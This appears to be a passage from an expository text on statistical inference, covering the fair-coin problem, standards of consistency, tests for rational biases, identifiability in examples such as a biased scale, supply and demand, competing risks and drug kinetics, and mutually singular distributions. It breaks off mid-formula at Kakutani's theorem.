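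The distinction matters in practice because an inquirer who knows only that no method is guaranteed to succeed doesn't know what would help. For example, more information about hidden ravens would help in the hard raven problem, but it would not help against the demon who shows every raven.

| Obstacle | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite data never prove the answer, though some method settles on it | Are all ravens black, if any exception would eventually appear? | Use that method and do without certainty |
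| The stream fixes the answer, but every method fails on some stream | Will the inquirer observe only finitely many nonblack ravens? | Assume a limit on the number of exceptions, or accept verification in the limit |
| The learner sees only members of the target | Is the target a finite set or the set of all natural numbers? | Add labelled nonmembers, or allow two guesses |
| No program can compute the predictions | Is a theory that predicts an uncomputable sequence of 0s and 1s true? | Find observations that a program can check against each other |
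| Two worlds with different answers share a stream | Are all ravens black, if some may stay hidden forever? | Rule out one of the worlds, or collect data that differ between them |

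## A fair coin and a biased coin can produce the same sequence

In the hard raven problem, two worlds share a data stream because a raven stays out of sight. Chance can have the same effect even when the inquirer sees everything. Suppose somebody tosses a coin forever to find out whether it is fair. A fair coin could alternate between heads and tails without end, and so could a coin that favours heads.

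Lin calls this the *fair coin problem*. A world now has the form

w = (e₁e₂e₃…, θ)

where each e is 1 for heads or 0 for tails, and θ is the coin's *bias*, its probability of landing heads. (Lin also lists the probability of every finite sequence, but θ determines these.) The background assumptions are that the bias never changes and that the tosses are independent. They allow any sequence to occur with any bias, so one admitted world is (1111…, 0.5), in which a fair coin always lands heads. Two others are (1010…, 0.5) and (1010…, 0.6). These two share a data stream, but the coin is fair in one and unfair in the other. By the proof for the hard raven problem, no inference method identifies the answer in the limit.

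People still learn a good deal about coins by tossing them, so there must be a lower standard that their methods meet.

### Three standards of success

Lin defines three standards, from the most to the least demanding:

- *Identification in the limit*: the standard used so far.
- *Probable identification*: for every admitted world and every probability below one, there is a sample size from which the method's chance of outputting exactly the true answer is higher than that probability.
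- *Probable approximation*: for every admitted world, every probability below one and every margin of error above zero, there is a sample size from which the method's chance of coming within that margin of the truth is higher than that probability.

Statisticians call a method *consistent* if it achieves probable identification or, when the question is about a quantity, probable approximation. Under all three standards, the sample size needed can vary from world to world.

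Lin proves that the best achievable standard is identification in the limit for the easy raven problem, probable identification for the fair coin problem, and probable approximation for the problem of finding a coin's exact bias. Lin advises aiming for the highest standard that the problem allows. On this view, statisticians are right to settle for consistency, because identification in the limit is impossible for their problems.

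Learning theorists can use the highest standard without assuming that the world is deterministic. In the world (111…, Yes), all ravens are black, but this could be by a law of nature or by luck. Lin shows that any method that identifies the answer in the limit also achieves probable identification, whatever probabilities one adds to the worlds.

### Testing whether the coin is fair

After n tosses, Lin's rule for the fair coin problem outputs Fair if the observed frequency of heads is within n^(−1/4) of 0.5, and Unfair otherwise. This margin is 0.1 after 10,000 tosses, 0.05 after 160,000 and 0.01 after 100 million.

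The margin has to shrink, or the rule would never detect a small bias. But it must shrink more slowly than the random variation in the frequency, or fair coins would keep failing. Bernoulli's law of large numbers gives a limit on that variation. For a coin with bias θ, the probability that the observed frequency is within ε of θ is at least

1 − 1/(4nε²).

If the coin is fair, the rule is right whenever the frequency is within n^(−1/4) of 0.5. Substituting n^(−1/4) for ε shows that this happens with probability at least 1 − 1/(4√n), which approaches one as n grows. At 10,000 tosses, this lower bound is 0.9975.

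Suppose instead that the bias is 0.6. After more than 160,000 tosses, the margin is less than 0.05, half the distance from 0.6 to 0.5. A frequency within the margin around 0.6 is then outside the margin around 0.5, so the rule outputs Unfair. By Bernoulli's law, the probability of this is again at least 1 − 1/(4√n), which is now more than 0.999. The same reasoning works for any other unfair coin, but the number of tosses needed depends on the bias.

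The rule becomes reliable for this coin well before the proof guarantees it. At 1,000 tosses the margin is about 0.18, so the rule almost always wrongly outputs Fair. At 10,000 tosses the upper edge of the margin is exactly 0.6, and the rule is right about half the time. By 20,000 tosses it is wrong less than once in 100,000 runs.

A coin with a bias of 0.501 takes far longer, and the proof's guarantee begins only above 16 trillion tosses. No sample size is enough for every unfair coin, because the bias could always be closer to 0.5. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition that explains this. A consistent method can have a single limit on its error rate across all the biases that fit a hypothesis only if those biases form a closed set, meaning that they do not come arbitrarily close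 to any allowed bias outside the set. The single bias 0.5 is a closed set, but the unfair biases are not, since 0.6, 0.51, 0.501 and so on approach 0.5. A tester can therefore limit in advance the risk of calling a fair coin unfair, but not the risk of calling an unfair coin fair.

### Why the exact bias is harder to find

Now suppose the inquirer wants to know the bias itself, which could be any number from 0 to 1. Lin proves by counting that no method achieves probable identification. There are only countably many finite sequences of heads and tails, and a method returns at most one number for each. But there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1, so the method never outputs some of them. If the bias is one of these, the method's chance of outputting the exact bias is zero at every stage.

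The inquirer can still approximate the coin's bias with high probability by reporting the observed frequency, a method philosophers call the *straight rule*. By Bernoulli's law, after 10,000 tosses the observed frequency is within 0.05 of the bias with probability at least 0.99.

The counting argument works only if the inquirer allows for uncountably many biases. Lin motivates probable approximation with an example from Peirce, in which the inquirer draws balls from an urn, putting each one back, to find the proportion that are white. But that proportion must be a rational number, and there are only countably many of those. The inquirer can list them as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on, and after n draws output the first one within n^(−1/4) of the observed frequency.

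If a third of the balls are white, the method must rule out 0, 1 and 1/2, which come before 1/3 on the list. The nearest, 1/2, is 1/6 away, so the guarantee begins once the margin is less than 1/12, at 20,736 draws. The same reasoning applies to every other proportion, so the method achieves probable identification. By Lin's own principle, the inquirer should then aim for the exact proportion.

### What a coin can do and what it will almost surely do

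A statistician may object that the sequences two coins share never turn up in practice. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of alternating for 20 tosses, starting with heads, and no chance of alternating forever. The same is true of a coin with a bias of 0.6. It is not obvious why a method should have to succeed in a world that has no chance of occurring.

But every other infinite sequence also has probability zero if the coin is fair, so an inquirer who ignored all sequences of probability zero would have none left. The objection has to be about sets of sequences instead.

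By the strong law of large numbers, the frequency of heads almost surely (with probability one) approaches the coin's bias as the tosses continue. The long-run frequency will therefore almost surely be 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.6 for a coin with a bias of 0.6. No sequence has both frequencies, so the sets of sequences that the two coins will almost surely produce don't overlap, even though the coins can produce the same sequences.

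In *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference*, Kelly and Genin describe a strict view on which no observation can refute a hypothesis about chance, since every sample is logically compatible with it and "disastrously misleading data are merely improbable". Karl Popper answered that scientists must first decide to treat sufficiently improbable events as ruled out, a proposal that *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) discusses. In the fair coin problem, an inquirer willing to ignore a set of sequences with probability zero can use a method that settles on the truth.

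Lin's n^(−1/4) rule is such a method, but Bernoulli's law is too weak to show it, because a method's error probability can fall to zero while the method still makes infinitely many errors. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a method almost surely makes only finitely many errors if its error probabilities across all stages have a finite sum. Lin's bound of 1/(4√n) on each error probability doesn't establish this, because the bounds have an infinite sum.

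Hoeffding's inequality gives a much smaller bound. It puts the chance that the frequency is at least ε away from the bias at no more than 2e^(−2nε²), where e is about 2.718. With ε equal to n^(−1/4), this becomes

2e^(−2√n).

These numbers add up to less than one, so if the coin is fair, the rule makes fewer than one error on average over the whole infinite sequence. If the coin is unfair, the same bound applies once the margin is less than half the distance from the bias to 0.5, which happens after finitely many stages. So whatever the bias, the rule almost surely makes only finitely many errors and then outputs the true answer forever.

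Boeken and colleagues show that this holds generally for independent observations from an unchanging source. If any method achieves probable identification between two hypotheses, some method almost surely settles on the true one. Their proof, adapted from Nobel, divides the data into many short blocks, applies the original method to each block and takes a majority vote. The length and number of the blocks grow with the data, and the chance of a wrong majority falls fast enough for the Borel–Cantelli lemma to apply.

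We can use probabilities to distinguish two hypotheses only if the hypotheses assign different probabilities to some possible data, as those of a fair coin and a biased coin do.

### Removing the misleading worlds

Suppose the long-run frequency of heads always equals the bias, rather than only with probability one. This assumption rules out the worlds (1010…, 0.6) and (1111…, 0.5) but keeps (1010…, 0.5). Each remaining stream is compatible with only one bias, because its long-run frequency of heads fixes the bias. Even so, no method identifies in the limit whether the coin is fair.

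The proof uses an adversary like the demon who chose which ravens to show. This one chooses the tosses:

1. Bring the frequency of heads to 0.75 and keep it there until the method outputs Unfair.
2. Bring the frequency to 0.625 and keep it there until the method outputs Unfair again.
3. Continue in the same way, halving the distance to 0.5 each time.

To reach a frequency and stay near it, the adversary shows heads whenever the current frequency is too low and tails otherwise.

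If the method at some point stops outputting Unfair for good, the adversary stays at its current step forever. The long-run frequency is then, for example, 0.625, so the coin is unfair and the method does not settle on the true answer. If every step ends, the frequency approaches 0.5, so the coin is fair, but the method outputs Unfair infinitely often. Against Lin's rule, the first three steps end after about 256, 4,100 and 65,500 tosses.

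The adversary needs biases that come arbitrarily close to 0.5. If the inquirer knows that the bias is either 0.5 or 0.6, and assumes that the long-run frequency equals the bias, then the rule "output Fair if the frequency is below 0.55" identifies the answer in every world consistent with those assumptions. Without the assumption about frequencies, the inquirer can't identify the answer even to this easier question, because both coins could produce 1010…. The fair coin problem therefore has two separate obstacles to identification in the limit, shared streams and biases arbitrarily close to 0.5, and the assumption about frequencies removes only the first.

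The inquirer could go further and remove every world in which Lin's rule fails to settle on the truth. For each bias, the removed sequences have a total probability of zero, and the rule settles on the truth in every remaining world. But removing those worlds amounts to assuming that the rule will work.

### Is the bias a rational number?

For some questions about a coin, even probable identification is impossible. One is whether the bias is rational, like 1/2 or 3/7, or irrational, like √2/2. Whatever method the inquirer uses, there is a bias for which it fails:

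1. List the rational numbers from 0 to 1 as r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on.
2. Choose an interval of biases that excludes r₁, and a rational bias inside it. If the method works for that bias, there is a stage n₁ at which it outputs Rational with a probability above 0.9.
3. For a fixed number of tosses, a small change in the bias changes this probability only slightly. The probability therefore stays above 0.9 throughout some smaller interval.
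4. Within that interval, choose another that excludes r₂, and repeat the process with a later stage n₂. Continue with r₃, r₄ and so on.
5. If each interval includes its endpoints, at least one bias lies in all of them. It must be irrational, because every rational number has been excluded at some step. But at each of the stages n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, the method outputs Rational with a probability above 0.9.

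For this bias, the method's chance of giving the true answer does not approach one.

In *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, Boeken and colleagues derive the same result from a general condition that extends work by Dembo and Peres (1994). For a coin, probable identification between two hypotheses is possible exactly when each corresponds to a countable union of closed sets of biases. "The coin is unfair" meets this condition because it is the union of "the bias is at least 0.1 from 0.5", "at least 0.01 from 0.5" and so on, but "the bias is irrational" does not meet it. Kelly's test for identification in the limit has the same form, with data streams in place of biases.

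Boeken and colleagues also consider an inquirer who knows that the bias is either rational or a rational number plus √2. Every interval, however small, contains numbers of both kinds, but a consistent method exists because both sets are countable. So the fact that every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers isn't enough to explain why the original question is hard.

*On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable* (Cover 1973) gives a method that works for nearly every bias, in one sense of "nearly". The method takes a list of the rational numbers, as in the urn example, and finds the first one that is close enough to the observed frequency. If this number comes early enough on the list, the method outputs Rational, and otherwise Irrational. As the data grow, the method requires a closer match but searches further down the list. Cover describes this as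 Occam's razor with the added option of rejecting every explanation as too complex.

Cover illustrates the idea with numbers revealed one decimal digit at a time:

| Number | After 1 digit | After 5 digits | After 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| e/10 = 0.271828182… | Rational | Irrational | Irrational |
| π/10 = 0.314159265… | Rational | Rational | Irrational |
| 1/7 = 0.142857142… | Irrational | Rational | Rational |

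The method is still wrong about π/10 after five digits because the fraction 71/226 also begins 0.31415 and comes early enough on the list.

Applied to coin tosses, Cover's method almost surely makes only finitely many errors if the bias is rational, or if it is irrational and outside a set of total length zero. The exceptions are irrational numbers that keep having unusually close matches early on the list. Cover lets the method change its answer only at widely spaced stages. Each stage has a set of biases with such a match, and the spacing makes the lengths of these sets add up to a finite number. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost every irrational bias then has only finitely many such matches. As with the raven rule, the inquirer never knows whether the last error has already happened.

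*Can One Decide the Type of the Mean from the Empirical Measure?* (Kulkarni and Zeitouni, 1990) simplifies the method and extends it from countable sets, such as the rationals, to some uncountable ones.

The set of exceptions has zero length but is very large in another sense. Wu and Santhanam (2020), in *Prediction with Eventual Almost Sure Guarantees*, prove that if a method almost surely settles on the truth for every rational bias, the irrational biases for which it does so form a *meagre* set, which is a countable union of sets that each miss some subinterval of every interval. Belot adds that such a method almost surely fails for all irrational biases outside some meagre set.

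Belot uses the question of whether a coin's bias is rational to criticise a view, loosely based on Reichenbach's, that we should believe a method's outputs only if it almost surely converges to the truth whatever the bias. The straight rule, which estimates the bias as the number of heads divided by the number of tosses, meets this condition, and its output is always a rational number. But no method for deciding whether the bias is rational meets it. On this view, someone who sees 520 heads in 1,000 tosses should believe that the bias is 0.52 but not that it is rational. Belot compares this to Newton announcing that gravity varies inversely as the square of distance while refusing to say whether it varies inversely as a polynomial.

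A defender of the view could reply that the straight rule only approximates the bias. The inquirer should then believe only that the bias is close to 0.52, which doesn't imply that it is a rational number. But this reply fails for Lin's n^(−1/4) rule, which almost surely settles on the exact answer to whether the coin is fair. When that rule outputs Fair, the view implies that the inquirer should believe that the bias is exactly 0.5 but should not believe that it is rational.

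## Statistical parameters that no amount of data can estimate

A consistent method can tell a fair coin from a biased one because the two give some data different probabilities. Even infinite data cannot distinguish hypotheses that agree on the probability of every possible data set. In Belot's example, tosses cannot show whether a coin is French or Canadian if both kinds have the same bias. The same problem can arise for quantities that people want to estimate, such as the effect of a tax or a disease.

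### A scale with an unknown error

Suppose a scale adds a fixed but unknown error a to a suitcase's true weight b. The readings vary at random, following a normal distribution with a mean of a + b and a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. If many readings average about 5 kilograms, the scale may be adding 1 kilogram to a 4-kilogram suitcase or 2 kilograms to a 3-kilogram suitcase.

The probability density of the readings x₁, …, xₙ is proportional to

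exp(−½[(x₁ − a − b)² + … + (xₙ − a − b)²]).

The density of the readings depends only on the sum of a and b. The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) both have the sum 5, so they give the same density to every possible set of readings, and no number of readings can distinguish them.

The inquirer learns the sum more precisely as readings accumulate. The average reading typically lies about 1/√n kilograms from a + b, which is 0.1 kilograms after 100 readings and 0.001 after a million. On a graph of b against a, the pairs that fit the readings well form a strip along a straight line, and more readings make the strip narrower without shortening it.

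A computer program will usually still return a single pair. Suppose the readings average exactly 5, and the program improves a first guess by always moving in the direction that improves the fit fastest. It then raises a and b by equal amounts, so it ends at (1, 4) if it starts at (0, 3), and at (2, 3) if it starts at (1, 2).

### Observational equivalence and identifiability

The vocabulary for such cases comes from economics. In *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950) define a *structure* as a probability distribution for the unobserved variables together with the equations that connect them to the observed ones. A *model* is the set of structures that the investigator allows, so it corresponds to the background assumptions. Two structures are *observationally equivalent* if they generate the same distribution of the observed variables. A model identifies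 a parameter in a given structure if the parameter has the same value in every equivalent structure in the model.

A parameter is *identifiable*, without further qualification, if different values of it always give different distributions of the data. If P(θ) is the distribution under hypothesis θ, and g(θ) is the value of the parameter, the condition is that

P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies g(θ₁) = g(θ₂).

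In the scale problem, a + b is identifiable, but a and b individually are not. The condition for identifiability resembles the one for strong learnability, except that the parameter must be a function of the distribution rather than of the data stream.

Koopmans and Reiersøl set sampling error aside by imagining an investigator who knows the distribution exactly, the limit that ever larger samples approach. They conclude that "anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference". *What can be estimated?* (2019) proves a matching theorem, that a parameter is identifiable if and only if some rule always returns its true value when given the exact distribution instead of a sample.

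### Why testing and estimation both fail

Statisticians often compare two hypotheses by their *likelihood ratio*, the probability (or density) of the data under one hypothesis divided by that under the other. If the hypotheses are observationally equivalent, the ratio is 1 for every data set of any size, so the data never favour either.

A hypothesis test can't tell the two pairs apart either. Before taking any readings, the tester chooses a set R of possible data sets, and rejects (1, 4) in favour of (2, 3) if the readings fall in R. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability of R when (1, 4) is true, and its *power* is the probability of R when (2, 3) is true. Since R has the same probability under both pairs, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has 5 percent power, whether it uses ten readings or ten million, and is no better than rejecting at random 5 percent of the time. By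 contrast, if a coin has a 0.6 probability of landing heads, a 5 percent test of whether it is fair detects the bias about half the time with 100 tosses and almost always with 1,000.

Estimation fails for the same reason that coin-tossing methods fail in the hard raven problem. A consistent method's estimates of the weight would have to converge to 4 under (1, 4) and to 3 under (2, 3). But the readings have the same distribution under both pairs, so the estimates do too.

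Hennig (2021), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*, states that any parameter with a consistent estimator must be identifiable. The converse is false. Whether a coin's bias is rational is identifiable, because it depends only on the distribution of the tosses, but it has no consistent estimator. Hennig also studies other cases in which different distributions cannot be told apart.

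Sometimes two hypotheses are equivalent only in some versions. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that the scale's error is between 0 and 2 kilograms, and the suitcase weighs either 4 kilograms or 3. With a weight of 4 the mean reading is between 4 and 6, and with a weight of 3 it is between 3 and 5. A long run of readings that average 5.7 would show that the suitcase weighs 4 kilograms, but an average of 4.5 fits both weights. The readings may therefore settle the weight, but this is not guaranteed. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) gives the rule that if two hypotheses have even one distribution in common, the power a test can guarantee is no higher than its false-alarm rate.

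### Supply and demand

Economists observe prices and quantities, but what they want to know is how buyers and sellers respond to prices. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, shows that even an unlimited record of a market may not contain the answer. Let p be the price and q the quantity sold, both measured from their averages, and suppose that

- demand is q = −βp + d,
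- supply is q = αp + s.

Here α and β are positive, so buyers want less at higher prices and sellers offer more. The shocks d and s stand for everything else that shifts the two curves, such as a new fashion or a bad harvest. They are independent and normal, with means of zero. Each observation is the point where the curves cross, so

p = (d − s)/(α + β) and q = (αd + βs)/(α + β).

The following two markets have different curves and different shocks.

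| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Demand slope, −β | −1 | −2 |
| Supply slope, α | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance of demand shock d | 1 | 2.5 |
| Variance of supply shock s | 1 | 0.625 |
| Variance of price | (1 + 1)/2² = 0.5 | (2.5 + 0.625)/2.5² = 0.5 |
| Variance of quantity | (1 + 1)/2² = 0.5 | (0.5² × 2.5 + 2² × 0.625)/2.5² = 0.5 |
| Covariance of price and quantity | (1 − 1)/2² = 0 | (0.5 × 2.5 − 2 × 0.625)/2.5² = 0 |

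The variances and covariance of two jointly normal variables with zero means determine their whole joint distribution, so the two markets are observationally equivalent. Milunovich (2026), in *Identification through Heteroskedasticity in One Lemma*, explains the problem by counting. The data determine three numbers, the two variances and the covariance, but there are four unknowns, the two slopes and the variances of the two shocks. In this example, any positive α and β whose product is 1 fit the data if the shocks have suitable variances. The data determine the product of α and β but not either one separately, much as the scale gives only a sum.

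Suppose the government charges sellers a tax of 1 on each unit. If p is still the price that buyers pay, supply becomes q = α(p − 1) + s. On average, the price rises by α/(α + β) and the quantity falls by αβ/(α + β). In market A, the price rises by 0.5 and the quantity falls by 0.5. In market B, the price rises by 0.2 and the quantity falls by 0.4, so sellers bear four fifths of the tax instead of half. The government cannot learn how buyers and sellers will share the tax from a record of the untaxed market, however long. It could identify the market from prices after the tax, but those are a different kind of data.

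A forecaster who only wants to predict next month's price in the untaxed market doesn't need the slopes, because the two markets give the same forecast. Koopmans and Reiersøl make the general point that the distribution of the observed variables is enough for prediction as long as the structure stays the same, but that predicting the effect of a change in the structure may require parameters that the distribution doesn't determine.

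The same past price and quantity also have different explanations in the two markets. Suppose that one month the price is 1 above its average and the quantity is average. In market A the shocks must have been d = 1 and s = −1, and each raised the price by 0.5. In market B they must have been d = 2 and s = −0.5, so demand raised the price by 0.8 and supply raised it by 0.2. *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (2026) finds that assuming only that demand curves slope down and supply curves slope up does not determine how much each kind of shock contributed to US inflation, either overall or in most categories of spending.

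### Why normal shocks make it harder

Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations, adds them together in various proportions, and passes off the results as the demand and supply equations. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false ones. Koopmans adds in a footnote that one could detect the fraud if the model required independent shocks, because mixing the equations can make the shocks dependent.

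If the shocks are normal, the prankster can get around this. To turn market A into market B, the prankster uses 1.5 times A's demand equation minus 0.5 times its supply equation as the new demand equation. The new supply equation is 0.25 times A's demand equation plus 0.75 times its supply equation. The new shocks are 1.5d − 0.5s and 0.25d + 0.75s. Their covariance is 1.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Milunovich notes that if the shocks are independent and at most one is normal, their distribution identifies the equations, apart from signs and labels.

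Koopmans and Reiersøl open with a similar case, in which an investigator wants the slope of a straight-line relationship between two quantities but measures both with normally distributed errors. If the true quantities are also normally distributed, any slope fits the data. If their distribution is skewed, the slope is identifiable. Normal errors are symmetrical, so all the skewness in the measurements comes from the true quantities, and comparing the skewness in the two measurements reveals the slope. Whether a parameter can be learned may therefore depend on which structure is true, not only on what the investigator assumes.

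### Competing causes of death

Medical researchers sometimes ask how long people or animals would live if a particular disease no longer killed them. Suppose laboratory animals die of either cancer or heart disease. In the usual theory, each animal has two potential survival times, one for each disease. Each is the age at which the animal would die if that disease were the only risk. Researchers can observe only the shorter time and the disease responsible. If an animal dies of cancer, they cannot find out when heart disease would have killed it.

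To get any further, researchers commonly assume that the two times are independent. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that they cannot test this assumption with the death records. However the two times are related, some model with independent times gives the same probability of dying from each disease at each age. That model takes the rate at which each disease kills the animals still alive at each age, and has the two diseases act independently at those rates.

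In one of Tsiatis's examples, the probability that the cancer time exceeds t₁ and the heart disease time exceeds t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂),

with age in arbitrary units. The last term makes the times dependent, so that animals with a long potential survival time for one disease tend to have a short one for the other. If cancer were the only risk, the share of animals alive at age t would be e^(−0.1t), which is 37 percent at age 10. But among the animals that are alive at age t when both risks are present, cancer kills at the rate 0.1 + 0.02t. A researcher who assumes independence will use that rate and calculate a share of e^(−0.1t − 0.01t²), or 14 percent at age 10. Both accounts fit the death records perfectly. (Tsiatis also plots a case with 0.1 in place of 0.02, but that formula gives some combinations of survival times a negative probability.)

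Tsiatis warns against treating a good fit as support for independence, because an independent counterpart always exists and would fit just as well if the assumption were false. In *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), Heckman and Honoré show that measured characteristics of each individual can overcome the problem, but only under further assumptions about how those characteristics affect survival. Koopmans and Reiersøl had already cautioned that such assumptions should come from knowledge of the subject, not from the wish to make an interesting parameter identifiable.

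### Age, period and cohort

Researchers who study how people change often want to separate the effects of age, period (the calendar year) and cohort (the year of birth), but cohort always equals period minus age. Suppose a test score rises by one point with each year of age, while period and cohort have no effect. The scores would be the same if age had no effect and they rose by one point with each calendar year and fell by one point with each later year of birth. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* explains that adding any number to the slopes for age and cohort and subtracting the same number from the slope for period leaves the fit unchanged. Some combinations of the slopes can still be estimated, and *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) estimates two of them, the age slope plus the period slope and the period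 slope plus the cohort slope. Departures from a straight line can be estimated too, so the data can reveal a sudden jump in one year even though they cannot separate the three steady trends.

### Harmless and substantive cases

Non-identifiability matters only if the equivalent hypotheses differ on something the inquirer wants to know. Suppose people's heights come from a mixture of two groups. Group 1 makes up 40 percent of the population and has a mean height of 165 centimetres, while group 2 has a mean of 178. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 gives different parameter values but the same distribution, and it changes nothing about the people. The statistician can decide that group 1 is the shorter group.

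Swapping two values does matter when each has a meaning of its own. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, introduces a software package with a model that one can read as describing a drug. The drug passes from the gut to the blood at rate k, the body removes it from the blood at rate g, and the inquirer measures only the amount in the blood. Suppose the blood contains none at the start. If k is 2, g is 1 and the gut starts with 1 unit, the amount in the blood at time t is

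2(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)).

If k is 1, g is 2 and the gut starts with 2 units, the amount at every moment is exactly the same as in the previous case. Without knowing the dose, the inquirer cannot tell a drug that the body absorbs quickly and removes slowly from one that it absorbs slowly and removes quickly. Only two answers are possible, but a doctor needs to know which is right to decide how often to give the drug.

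Overlooking an equivalent hypothesis can also lead researchers to a false conclusion about people. Their counts of accidents per person often roughly followed a negative binomial distribution. This distribution arises if some people are always more likely than others to have accidents, and *Statistical Identifiability* reports that the idea of accident proneness grew from the mistaken belief that this was the only way it could arise. But it also arises if everyone starts with the same risk and each accident makes another more likely, so total counts for a single period fit both explanations. An employer might reassign accident-prone workers under the first explanation and help people recover after an accident under the second.

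### Non-identifiability and imprecision

A parameter can be identifiable and still be very hard to estimate. Suppose the scale has a second setting that multiplies the weight by 1.01 before adding the same error, so that the mean reading is a + 1.01b. The difference between the two means is 0.01b, which makes b identifiable. With 200 readings on each setting, the standard error of the estimated weight is 10 kilograms, so the estimate is useless, but with two million on each it falls to 0.1 kilograms. With the first setting alone, no number of readings is enough to estimate b, because their distribution depends on a and b only through their sum.

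After 200 readings the two situations look much alike, since a wide range of weights fits the data in both. They differ in the *Fisher information matrix*, which describes how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. With n readings on the first setting only, the determinant of this matrix is zero however large n is. With n readings on each setting, it is 0.0001n², which is small at first but grows with the data.

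Modellers in biology call these two problems a lack of *structural identifiability* and a lack of *practical identifiability*. Structural identifiability concerns what perfect, noise-free measurements would determine, and practical identifiability concerns what finite, noisy ones do. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) points out that practical identifiability has no generally accepted definition, and proposes one based on whether the Fisher information matrix is invertible. When the matrix isn't invertible, the paper adds a term to the fitting criterion so that every parameter gets a definite estimate. Such a term can make a calculation stable, but the data still don't favour any one of several equivalent hypotheses.

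The same caution applies to the *intrinsic estimator*, which *Joinpoint regression and age-period-cohort analyses of global and Chinese acute hepatitis C* uses to obtain separate effects of age, period and cohort. The estimator selects, from all the solutions that fit equally well, the one with no component in the direction that the data leave open. Applied to the scale, this rule would split a total of 5 kilograms into 2.5 kilograms each of error and weight, a unique answer that there is no reason to think is true.

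### Checking a model before fitting it

Alsammani recommends checking structural identifiability before estimating anything, because more data of the same kind cannot help with a parameter that fails the check. The modeller first writes down the equations, what the instruments will measure and which starting values are known. Software then tests whether each parameter is *locally* identifiable, meaning that at most finitely many values fit perfect data, and *globally* identifiable, meaning that only one does. If some parameters fail, the software searches for combinations of them that the data determine. For example, if a quantity decays at the rate pq, then p = 2 and q = 3 give the same curve as p = 1 and q = 6, so the modeller can estimate only the product.

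Which quantities can be estimated depends on what the researcher measures. In the standard model of an epidemic, people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. According to Alsammani's software, a perfect record of new infections determines the infection rate, the recovery rate and the numbers of susceptible and infected people, but not the number who have recovered. People who recovered before the record began have no effect on later infections, so there could be any number of them.

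The software may also report that a parameter is globally identifiable when a single experiment can't determine it. In one of Alsammani's examples, the inquirer measures a constant x and the quantity θx + θ², and wants to know θ. If x is 1 and the second measurement is 6, θ could be 2 or −3. A second experiment, in which x is 2 and the second measurement is 8, leaves 2 or −4, so together the experiments show that θ is 2. The software reports that θ is globally identifiable, with a warning that this may hold only for several experiments. An older program, DAISY, also reports that θ is globally identifiable.

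Alsammani observes that modellers still underuse these checks and apply them inconsistently, partly because interpreting the results takes some mathematics and the computations can be slow for large models. Some modellers now combine such equations with neural networks, but they still need the checks. If two sets of parameter values produce the same measurements, training a network on those measurements cannot determine which set is right.

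## Endless records that still carry too little information

A long enough run of tosses almost surely shows whether a coin is fair or lands heads with probability 0.6, because the probabilities of the data differ between the two cases. But hypotheses that differ in this way can't always be told apart, even with an infinite record.

Suppose a receiver picks up noise, and an engineer wants to know whether the noise hides a fading signal. Without a signal, the readings are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. With a signal, the only difference is that reading n has mean 1/n. The two hypotheses assign different probabilities at every reading, yet an engineer with the whole infinite record would answer wrongly about 26 percent of the time.

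### Singular and mutually absolutely continuous distributions

Two probability distributions over data streams are *mutually singular* if some set of streams has probability one under the first and probability zero under the second. A fair coin and a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads give mutually singular distributions, because their long-run frequencies of heads almost surely differ. Two distributions are *mutually absolutely continuous* if they agree on which sets of streams have probability zero, though they may assign different probabilities to other sets.

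Mathematicians often call mutually absolutely continuous distributions "equivalent". This is a much weaker relation than observational equivalence, which requires the distributions to be identical.

Every finite sequence of heads and tails has a positive probability under both coins, so only the infinite record can reveal that their distributions are singular. If two distributions are singular, their likelihood ratio almost surely goes to zero or infinity as the data grow, so an inquirer who always chooses the hypothesis with the higher likelihood almost surely settles on the true one. If they are mutually absolutely continuous, the ratio almost surely approaches some positive number, so further data eventually hardly change it.

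No method can be consistent in the second case. Zhang (2004), in *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics*, gives the argument for estimators, and it works in the same way for two hypotheses P and Q:

1. Suppose a method is consistent. Its chance of outputting P then approaches one if P is true, and its chance of outputting Q approaches one if Q is true.
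2. Choose a series of stages at which the method's error probabilities under P are below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the method almost surely outputs P at all but finitely many of the chosen stages if P is true.
3. The streams on which it does otherwise have probability zero under P, so they also have probability zero under Q.
4. If Q is true, the method therefore almost surely outputs P at all but finitely many of the chosen stages. Its chance of outputting Q at those stages approaches zero, which contradicts line 1.

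### When a fading signal can be detected

Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 that independent observations allow nothing between these two cases. *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals. Part II* (2021) states the theorem as follows. Suppose that, for each observation taken alone, the two hypotheses give mutually absolutely continuous distributions. Measure how much the distributions of observation n overlap by

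Hₙ = ∫ √(pₙ(x) qₙ(x)) dx,

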